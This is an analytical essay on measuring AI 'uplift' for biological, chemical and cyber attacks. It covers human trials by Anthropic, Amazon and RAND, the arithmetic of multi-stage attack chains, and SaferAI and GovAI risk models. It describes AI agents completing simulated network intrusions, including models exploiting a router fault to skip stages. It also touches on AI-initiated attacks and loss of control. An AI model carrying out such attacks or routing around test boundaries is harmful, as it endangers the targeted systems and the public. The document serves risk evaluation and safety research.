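Anthropic has run more trials with human participants than most developers. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises one from 2025, in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. It lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old.

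Later trials used people with more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. They had 16 hours of working time. Graders used a 96-point scale and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The system card gives these results, alongside those of an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5:

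| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview trial had a control group of six biologists with only the internet, and the Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of eleven. Anthropic says that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. Scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it have circulated, but the card's text gives neither number, and *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group. The control figures may differ because there were two control groups. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is safer to cite the significant improvement than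 either pair of scores.

The improvement was also only partial. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which is another reason for caution. The Opus 4.5 groups had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, and with ten people in a group, a few strong or weak participants can change the average.

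The agent's result fits what Zhang and colleagues found with novices. Working alone, the model did about as well as biologists who had access to it. There were only five runs, but they give no sign that a doctorate in biology added much to the model's written work on this task.

In a second exercise, ten PhD-level biologists each used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found serious gaps in even the best plans. Specialists in fields such as virology and biological defence also used the model, and most produced plans that they judged largely feasible. Anthropic assumes that such specialists can produce credible plans without the model, so their results don't show that it helped them more. It therefore relied mainly on the specialists' own ratings of how much the model had helped. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert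 meaningful time. Several specialists thought that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them pointed out that people are also worst at noticing errors outside their own field, so the help may have looked better than it was.

In a study reported in the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be right, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view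 thought the task impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so nobody knows how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been.

Most of the card's other evidence from people is ratings by expert and non-expert testers. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, observes that Anthropic's conclusion about the most dangerous tier depends mostly on exercises of this kind. An expert's estimate of how much a model helped is useful, but the expert has to guess how well they would have done without it.

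### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about which tier deserves the most attention. The argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people without training in biology and 200,000 with doctorates in it, and one person in a million in each group would attempt a mass killing. There would then be 300 potential attackers without training and 0.2 with doctorates. A potential attacker with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

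However, a biologist's gain could be more than 1,500 times a novice's. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from zero to one in 100,000, and a biologist's from 1% to 3%, the expected number of additional successful attacks would be 300 × 0.00001 = 0.003 from novices and 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 from biologists. Nobody knows the real values well enough to say which group would add more. The calculation also assumes that both groups are equally willing to attack, which is doubtful. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited trained scientists.

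Those who would rather study experts also argue that an expert who lacks one skill can benefit from a model still far too weak to get a novice through the whole project, as in the invented example of the ten skills. If developers wait until novices succeed, people with some training may already have had dangerous help for years. On this view, a reassuring result like Hong and colleagues' provides little evidence about the people who should cause concern first.

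Measuring both tiers would be better than choosing between them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can make specialised biological software usable by novices and also let experts generate and test many more designs. A study of novices alone would miss the second effect. For an early warning, though, the timing argument is stronger, and it favours studying people in the middle, such as biology graduates who lack a few particular techniques. Their unaided chance of success is neither close to zero nor close to certain, so a study can detect a change in it.

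Laboratory evidence is thinnest for trained biologists. Hong and colleagues and Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited beginners for their laboratory trials, while OpenAI and Anthropic asked their experts for written work. No published trial appears to have measured how much a model helps trained biologists at the bench.

Cost is one reason, and the variety among experts is another. A researcher three years past a doctorate and the head of a laboratory may both count as experts, and differences between them can hide the effect of a model. A crossover design reduces this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with the model and one without. If N people each do one task, half with the model and half without, the variance of the estimated effect is 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of individual scores. If all N do both tasks, it is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N, where ρ is the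 correlation between a person's two scores. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to a tenth, so 20 experts give as precise an estimate as 200 would in separate groups. However, it is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other.

### Recruits in place of attackers

Whatever the tier, the participants are not attackers. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. Such precautions are necessary, but they favour law-abiding people willing to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, and reasoned that this gave participants little incentive to cheat. It also gave them little incentive to keep going when a task became tedious. A real attacker might persist for months,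 or give up sooner than someone paid to stay.

Attackers may also use models differently from study participants. OpenAI let participants with access to GPT-4 choose whether to use it, and some never did. OpenAI considered this realistic because an attacker might wrongly dismiss language models as useless. A determined attacker could also practise with them for far longer than a study allows.

The researchers also supply the motive by choosing the task and asking everyone in both groups to attempt it. A study therefore estimates how much a model changes the chance of success among people who are already trying. If a model led more people to attempt an attack by making it seem easier, the study would not detect this, because everyone in the control group is trying too.

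## What counts as success when an attack has many stages?

Even when everyone in a study is attempting an attack, the researchers have to decide what counts as success. For example, someone who wants to steal a company's data must get into its network, find the machine that holds the data, gain permission to read it and copy it out before anyone intervenes. An ordered set of stages like this, all of which must succeed, is called an attack chain. A study can use completion of the whole chain as its endpoint or score each stage separately, and the two methods can give very different impressions of the same model.

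### Multiplying along the chain

Let p_k be the chance of passing stage k for an attacker who has passed all the earlier stages. The chance of completing a chain of n stages is then

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n.

An invented attack with five stages shows how quickly this product shrinks:

| Chance of passing each stage | Calculation | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 50% | 0.5^5 | 3.1% |
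| One at 90%, four at 50% | 0.9 × 0.5^4 | 5.6% |
| All five at 60% | 0.6^5 | 7.8% |
| All five at 90% | 0.9^5 | 59% |

A model that greatly raises the chance of success at one stage adds only 2.5 percentage points to the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because the attacker still has a 50% chance of failing at each of the other four stages. A model that helps a little at every stage adds more. The risk ratio for the whole chain is the product of the ratios at each stage, so five ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 2.5, and five ratios of 1.8 multiply to about 19.

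Which stage improves also matters. If an attacker succeeds 90% of the time at each of four stages and 1% of the time at the fifth, they complete the chain 0.66% of the time. Making one of the easy stages certain raises this to 0.73%, while raising the hard stage from 1% to 10% raises it to 6.6%. The average of the five stage scores would be nearly the same in all three cases.

Researchers score stages partly because completed chains are rare. A study would need roughly 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in completion rate from 3.1% to 5.6%. About 20 in each group would be enough to detect the rise from 50% to 90% at the stage where the model helped, provided everyone attempts that stage. If people stop where they fail, only one in sixteen unaided participants reaches the fifth stage, which is why Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted to let people attempt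 each segment regardless of how they did on the previous one.

The other reason is safety, since researchers cannot let participants finish a biological or chemical attack to see whether it works. For hacking, they can build a network for participants to break into and let them complete the whole attack.

### Whole attacks on simulated systems

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, including novices and people with technical skills, attempted cybersecurity challenges that formed three end-to-end attack chains. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the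 other half worked without AI.

Most of the effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence of how much the models helped.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most, but they call the evidence limited. A rough calculation supports their caution. If novices made up half of the participants, about 39 in each group, and around half of them succeeded, the margin of error on the novices' 18-point gain would be about 22 points either way. The margin on the difference between the two skill levels' gains (18 points against 5) would be about 31 points.

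AI helped novices mostly on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to an "execution" boost across all the tasks. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. If motivation was part of it, the trial detected a small version of an effect that uplift studies usually miss, since a model that keeps people from giving up may also lead more people to start.

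A pattern like this is hard to interpret because the people who reach a later stage are no longer a random sample. Suppose each group has 100 people, 40 skilled and 60 unskilled. Without AI, only the skilled people pass the first stage, and 30 of those 40 pass the second. With AI, all the skilled people and 40 of the unskilled pass the first stage. At the second stage, AI raises the chance of passing from 75% to 85% for skilled people and from 25% to 35% for unskilled people, so 34 + 14 = 48 of the 80 pass, or 60%.

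| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed stage 1 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Passed stage 2, among those who reached it | 30 of 40 (75%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Passed both stages, among everyone | 30 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

The model helped everyone at the second stage, but comparing only the people who reached that stage makes the model look harmful there. Counting everyone in each group avoids this error. Hong and colleagues counted this way when they found the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 laboratory steps. But an early lead can carry over into this count, so it can't show how much the model helped at a later step. Starting everyone afresh at each stage would separate the model's help at that stage from any earlier lead.

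The same problem affects the trial's results on speed. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant, and both compare only finishers, who may have differed between the two groups.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of everyone with access, needed at least three follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured help from models with safeguards on, while the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models without safety classifiers.

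Actual misuse may not be concentrated in the early stages. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports that over this period the use of AI to look for accounts inside breached networks rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic concludes that AI can now carry out late-stage techniques for people who once lacked the knowledge to use them. Anthropic included only cases with enough detail to assess, and its data record what users asked a model to do, so they can't establish what those users would have managed without it.

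### Grading a plan stage by stage

For weapons, researchers usually ask participants for a written plan. In a study Amazon ran on one of its models before release, Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 participants, each working as a one-person "red team". (The group sizes listed in the paper add up to 531.) The study covered all four CBRN domains. Except in the nuclear domain, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course and could not have a completed degree in the subject.

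Participants had six hours to write a plan, using either the model or only a search engine. On the second day, one of the groups without the model had four more hours to revise its plans using the model. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which plans involved the model. Technical experts judged whether the science at each stage was accurate and complete and how likely it was to work, while operational experts judged whether the attacker could carry out the practical side and avoid being stopped. Both kinds of expert also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed.

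Amazon set a rule for calling an improvement "material". At least one score had to pass two tests:

- The improvement was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.
- It was at least 10% of the scale, which means 10 percentage points on an estimated probability.

The score had to pass both tests in two comparisons, first between plans written from scratch with and without the model, and then between revised plans and the originals. Only the radiological domain met this rule. In the chemical domain, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not the science, and the biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

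Requiring a gain in both comparisons partly makes up for the lack of a group that revised its plans without the model, because an extra day's work cannot explain a gain in plans written from scratch. But a model that was excellent at writing plans and useless at revising them would not meet this requirement, even though an attacker could use it to write a plan from scratch. This is a realistic worry because the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain.

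The 10% requirement can also miss small gains that compound across stages. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five stages from 50% to 59%, no stage gains 10 points, but the chance of completing the whole chain more than doubles, from 3.1% to 7.1%. That is a rise of only 4 points, so an accurate estimate for the whole plan wouldn't meet the requirement either. The statistical test can be just as strict. With five graded stages, a plan has 29 scores, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0017. A study can therefore find no material uplift even when a model helps a little at every stage.

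The study also measured the quality of the model's instructions. In every domain, experts judged that at least 19% of the model-assisted plans they assessed showed expert-level instruction, above Amazon's threshold of 10%. Yet the plans met the rule for material uplift in only one domain. People with a search engine can sometimes write plans about as good as those written by people with an expert-level adviser.

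Amazon also compared the plans with past plots. Of 42 known radiological plots in a database, three (7%) ended with the attacker using the material. The experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans an average chance of at least 23% of getting that far, which is above the historical rate. The chemical plans fell short, with an 11% chance against a historical rate of 55%. The historical rate is a baseline, not a control, so plans written without the model might also have exceeded it. It is also lower in domains where attackers have failed more often, so a 23% chance is enough to exceed the rate for radiological plots but not for chemical ones.

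### From a plan to an attack

A good grade means an expert thinks a plan would work. Gupta and colleagues say that nobody carried out the plans and that the experts' estimates are projections, so nobody could check whether the experts were too optimistic. People often overestimate the chance that every step in a series will go right. A 23% chance of success over the four graded stages of a radiological plan requires an average of about 69% per stage, which seems high for plans that beginners wrote in a few hours. Experts and forecasters have overestimated beginners before. Their prediction for the AI group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was about five times too high.

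Studies of written work have also found larger effects than studies of practical work. Zhang and colleagues reported a 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks, measured as an odds ratio, while Hong and colleagues, who used models from the same period, found no significant difference in the laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone. Writing a feasible protocol is an achievement, but the person still has to carry it out. However, Transformer also reports that internal AISI studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

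Hong and colleagues' records show one way that help with planning can fail to improve the work itself. In the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and order suitable materials. Those with AI sent in their first orders sooner, so a study that measured only time to a first plan would have found a clear benefit. But they asked for the correct materials about as often as the control group, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

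A plan score can also understate the danger, because real attackers can return to a model during the attack, show it what went wrong and change the next step. A study that ends when the plan is finished doesn't measure this help. Practical trials do, but they cost much more and can cover only the stages that researchers can make safe.

### Whether the stages combine

Suppose a study finds a 50% success rate at each of five stages. If everyone has the same ability and luck decides each stage separately, 3.1% of people will complete all five. But suppose instead that half of the people have a 90% chance of success at each stage and the other half have a 10% chance. The success rate at each stage is still 50%, but about 30% of people will complete all five, nearly all of them from the more capable half, so the risk is almost ten times as high.

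Hong and colleagues' results show the same thing with real people. Multiplying the success rates for their three core tasks gives an estimate of how many people should have completed all three:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three success rates | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| People who actually completed all three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the rates gives a completion rate that is far too low for both groups, presumably because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. Slightly fewer people in the AI group finished, a difference well within chance, but the multiplied rates are two-thirds higher with AI. The formula requires the success rate at each stage among people who passed the previous ones, and studies often publish the rate among all participants. A risk model that multiplies published rates, or estimates based on them,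 can have the same error. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, which can represent dependence between stages, but someone still has to supply the conditional probabilities.

Stages can also fail to fit together. Amazon told its experts to grade each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This is the right instruction for estimating conditional probabilities, but a grader who follows it may not notice that one stage needs more material than the previous stage would produce. Graders can catch this only when they grade the whole plan. Even Hong and colleagues' main endpoint didn't fully test whether the stages fit together, because participants could work on several tasks in parallel and didn't have to carry one product through every stage.

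Some of the most dangerous help that AI gives attackers may be in linking the stages of an attack. Anthropic matched the 13,873 actions in its misuse analysis to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Help Net Security, every action fitted a category, but the catalogue has no category for running a whole chain autonomously or changing course when a stage fails. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score, but its techniques were comparable to those of medium-risk users, so a checklist of separate techniques would have made it look fairly ordinary. Anthropic expects that the best sign of a dangerous user will increasingly be the software built around a model to link the stages.

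Even an "end-to-end" test covers only the stages between its chosen start and end points. AISI describes its simulated networks as attack chains that start once the attacker has initial access, so a success rate on such a network leaves out the work of choosing a target and getting in.

### Would the same stages stop an AI agent?

A stage where most participants fail may be a barrier only to people, so it may not protect society from attacks carried out by AI systems. AISI, quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

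RAND tested this with the challenges from its own trial. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had almost never solved the harder ones, even with a chatbot and eight hours. The agent used newer models than the participants had, so the difference reflects both better models and the change from advising a person to doing the work. Still, within months of the trial, the human failure rate was no longer a useful guide to what an attacker could achieve.

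An agent may also skip a stage. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress another model had left on a target system. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router fault in AISI's hardened test network let two OpenAI models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The two models completed the attack in every finished run. Researchers who score a fixed list of stages assume that the attacker will follow the list. Scoring against an attack tree requires a weaker assumption, because the tree shows alternative routes to the same goal. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests for AI hacking ability, derives its scenarios from such trees.

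The more steps an attack has, the more its success depends on the attacker's reliability at each step. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses one simulated attack with 32 steps and another with seven. If an attacker gets only one attempt at each step, a 90% success rate per step completes the 32-step attack 3.4% of the time, and a 98% success rate completes it 52% of the time. An agent that can notice a failure and easily try again may not need to be so reliable.

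How much repeated attempts help depends on what a failure costs. Return to the invented chain of five stages at 50%, and let the attacker retry each stage until it works or a defender steps in. If a failed try leads to discovery with probability d, the chance of getting past one stage is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5d):

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of completing the chain |
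|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 83% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 13% |
| 100% | 50% | 3.1% |

The attacker is equally skilled in every row. AISI says its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, which puts them close to the top row, where patience is enough. The hardened network added automated protection but still had nobody responding to intrusions. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although these tests would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

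## How is a study result turned into an estimate of risk?

A success rate is the chance that one attempt succeeds, either at a single stage or across a whole attack chain. A developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how many attempts to expect in a year and how much damage a successful one would do. A risk model combines these numbers into an estimate of harm.

### Four factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the usual approach. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. For deliberate misuse, they multiply four factors:

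expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage counts as $10 million. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI could lead more people to attack and could also let each attacker work faster.

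An uplift trial mostly informs the third factor:

| Factor | Where estimates usually come from | What an uplift trial can add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Police and intelligence reports, past cases, expert judgement | Sometimes the share of people who have the necessary ability |
| Attempts per actor | Incident records, expert judgement | Sometimes the time that AI saves |
| Probability of success | Past attacks, tests on simulated networks, expert judgement | The difference between people with and without the AI model |
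| Damage per success | Insurance claims, ransom payments, surveys of victims | Usually nothing |

If an AI model doubles the success rate in a trial, and the other three factors stay the same, expected harm doubles. Analysts would normally use the ratio from the trial rather than the rates themselves, because volunteers in a laboratory don't succeed as often as real attackers. Even the ratio may not apply to attackers who already succeed often, because they have less room to improve.

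The trial can inform the first factor if the analyst counts capable people. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the policy institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) asks what would happen if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. He uses historical cases, expert judgement and rates from comparable events to estimate how much that increase would change the risk of a bioterrorist attack.

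An analyst must avoid counting the same gain twice. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 20 of them are able to, and an AI model raises that number to 40. The analyst could enter this in the formula as 1,000 actors whose chance of success rises from 2% to 4%, or as an increase from 20 capable actors to 40. Doubling both the number of actors and their chance of success would make the risk look four times as high, when it has only doubled.

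### SaferAI's nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies the four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of the nine are ransomware attacks by equally skilled attackers, one on small companies and the other on large ones.

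For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimated a baseline, which is the annual damage if attackers had no AI or got a negligible benefit from it. They counted the benefit as negligible if the AI could not solve even the easiest test problem in their analysis. Most of their figures came from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To check that such reviews worked, the team once falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This was a small test with only one reviewer, though most risk models are not tested even this much.

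This baseline will be hard to update, because newer incident records increasingly include attacks in which AI played a part.

Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI changes each factor. They regard uplift trials as one of the most comprehensive kinds of evidence, but chose not to rely on them because trials are expensive and their results apply to particular AI models that developers soon replace. Instead, the team used scores on two sets of hacking problems. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find.

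Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 the researchers approached, then linked the scores to real attacks. For example, they estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step of an attack with an AI model that could solve a particular problem but none harder. They discussed their estimates and revised them. One risk model, for ransomware against small companies, required about 50 estimates from each expert, along with ranges and reasons.

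Repeating that process for the other eight risk models would have been too much work, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Most of the published estimates of how much AI models help attackers were therefore generated by an AI model.

Human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the increase the simulated experts expected.

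With the best AI available in late 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models. It fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues say it fell because the simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and because small reductions in several factors multiply into a large one.

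The other reason is an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team calculated the mean as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 15, with 2 as the most likely value. The mean is (1 + 8 + 15) / 6 = 4. A simulated expert who believes AI helps might raise the most likely value to 2.5 but give a narrower range, from 1 to 4. The mean is then (1 + 10 + 4) / 6 = 2.5, so the estimate falls even though the most likely value rose. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, so the two falls are weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

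Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They hope that publishing the numbers will help experts see where they disagree. Trials could help check the risk models, and the team would like to record its predictions for cyber uplift studies before the results are known.

### Harm by type of attacker

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter formula. They multiply the number of attacks per year, which combines actors and attempts, by the probability of success and the damage per success. They want to find a common standard for when AI companies should add safeguards.

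The calculation begins with an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The next step is to divide this total among ten kinds of attack in five attacker tiers, from low-skilled criminals to states. For phishing, the assumptions are 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion.

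To estimate the harm that AI adds, they consider an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and suppose that anyone can pay to use it. They assume that it leads to extra attempts, equal to some percentage of the baseline number, and that these attempts have a success rate of their own. Phishing gets 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of them succeed. At $10,000 each, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Adding up the ten kinds of attack by tier gives these totals:

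| Attacker tier | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low-skilled, many attacks) | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5 (states) | $30 billion | Less than $0.1 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues stress that they chose the inputs to illustrate the method. They set the baseline rows to total $500 billion, so the split between tiers is not a finding.

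The total for AI depends heavily on the assumed number of extra attempts. If those attempts succeeded only as often as attacks do now, they would still account for about $59 billion of the $67.9 billion. The calculation covers only extra attempts, so it leaves out how much better people do at attacks they would have attempted anyway, which is the gain an uplift trial is designed to measure. If AI also raised the success rate of existing attacks in the three lowest tiers to the levels assumed for the extra ones, it would add another $96.5 billion, which is more than the published total.

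The success rates are uncertain too. For tier 3, Anterola and colleagues use 60%, because Mythos Preview completed six out of ten runs of the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. An AI agent working alone on a network without active defenders is a doubtful stand-in for a criminal group attacking a real company. They also calculate a rate of 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, using figures from SaferAI's ransomware work. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. The lower rate would reduce the estimated harm that AI adds in tier 3 from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

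Anterola and colleagues treat the extra attempts as a percentage of today's number, which depends on how many people carry out attacks and how fast they work. If AI systems ran attacks by themselves, one person might launch many times as many attempts as a human team could. Their most important warning is that the number of attacks may then depend on what AI can do, and no longer on how many attackers there are, so they consider their estimates conservative in this respect.

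### When agents make the attempts

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 people are willing to carry out an attack and each attempts it once every 20 years on average, which makes 10 attempts a year. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed. An uplift trial then finds that an AI model doubles the success rate to 4%. Later, AI agents become able to run the whole attack, and the number of attempts rises to 1,000 a year.

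| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the AI model | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| People with the AI model as an adviser | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| AI agents running the attempts | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |

The trial correctly predicts the rise in successes from 0.2 to 0.4. The rise from 0.4 to 40 comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the success rate is 4% in both rows. The final number of successes is 200 times that in the world without AI. The higher success rate accounts for a factor of two, and the additional attempts account for a factor of 100.

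A larger or better-run trial would not have revealed this, because researchers fix the number of attempts in advance. A trial could find no uplift while the risk rises steeply. If agents succeeded 2% of the time, no more often than people without AI, 1,000 attempts a year would still produce 20 successes.

The difference also matters for a rule based on the trial's result. A developer that adds safeguards only when an AI model makes people at least five times as likely to succeed would add none in this example, because the ratio is 2.

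### Can a better volume term fix the model?

The formula itself can handle the larger number. Analysts need a different way to estimate attempts per actor, based on what limits an agent and not on how often people have attacked in the past. Money is one limit:

attempts per actor = budget / cost per attempt.

If each of the 200 people spends $250 a year and an attempt costs $50, each can afford five attempts a year, for a total of 1,000. An attacker may also run short of stolen accounts, servers or time to supervise the agents, and the tightest of these limits sets the number of attempts. Testers can measure some of these limits by recording what an attempt costs and how long it takes, and by finding out how many agents one person can manage.

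Putting a much larger number into the formula without adjusting the other factors would be a mistake, though. Suppose the 4% success rate means that four of every 100 targets have a weakness the agent can exploit. If agents make 1,000 attempts against the same 100 targets, they will break into four of them, not 40. The attempts may also fail together, because copies of the same agent tend to use the same methods and one new defence could stop most of them. A wave of attacks also gives defenders a reason to build that defence.

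Current risk models mostly leave out these connections. SaferAI's models don't cover in detail how defenders would respond, and they don't link the number of actors to the probability of success, although more people may try an attack once it becomes easier. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI doesn't help defenders. They calculate that if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

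The evidence is also weakest for the factors that determine how many attacks are attempted. SaferAI's human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew when they considered AI that could solve harder problems. In the nine risk models, the number of attempts per actor was never the main reason for a change in risk. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to run them. Both limits are plausible for human attackers, but there is little evidence of how much they would constrain a person running a thousand AI agents.

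Multiplying a baseline by a ratio does not work for attacks that nobody attempts today, because zero times any ratio is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. For such attacks, an analyst has to estimate the number of future attempts without an existing number to start from, which is much harder than estimating how far AI would increase one.

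The formula starts with the number of people who want to cause harm, so if that number is zero, expected harm is zero, however capable the AI. That is reasonable for a delegated attack, where a person chose the aim, but it rules out an AI-initiated attack by definition. Murray and colleagues expect their method to extend to loss of control over AI, and they count the presence of an actor among the features that make this possible, though they acknowledge that such scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. When selecting scenarios, they favoured familiar kinds of attack over new ones, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker, which they thought would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

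The assumption of human intent also affects how the risk models treat access. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of harm by a factor that depends on who can use the AI model. When a developer admits only customers it has checked, they reduce the harm from the lowest tier of attackers to 0.1% of its level under public access, and the harm from states to 9%. When only the developer's own staff can use the model, they put the harm close to zero, since an attacker would have to be an insider, break in or steal the model. These reductions make sense if the danger comes from the user, but they are no reason to expect less harm from an agent that begins an attack while working for an honest customer or inside the company that built it.

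## What does uplift mean when a person gives the order and the AI does the work?

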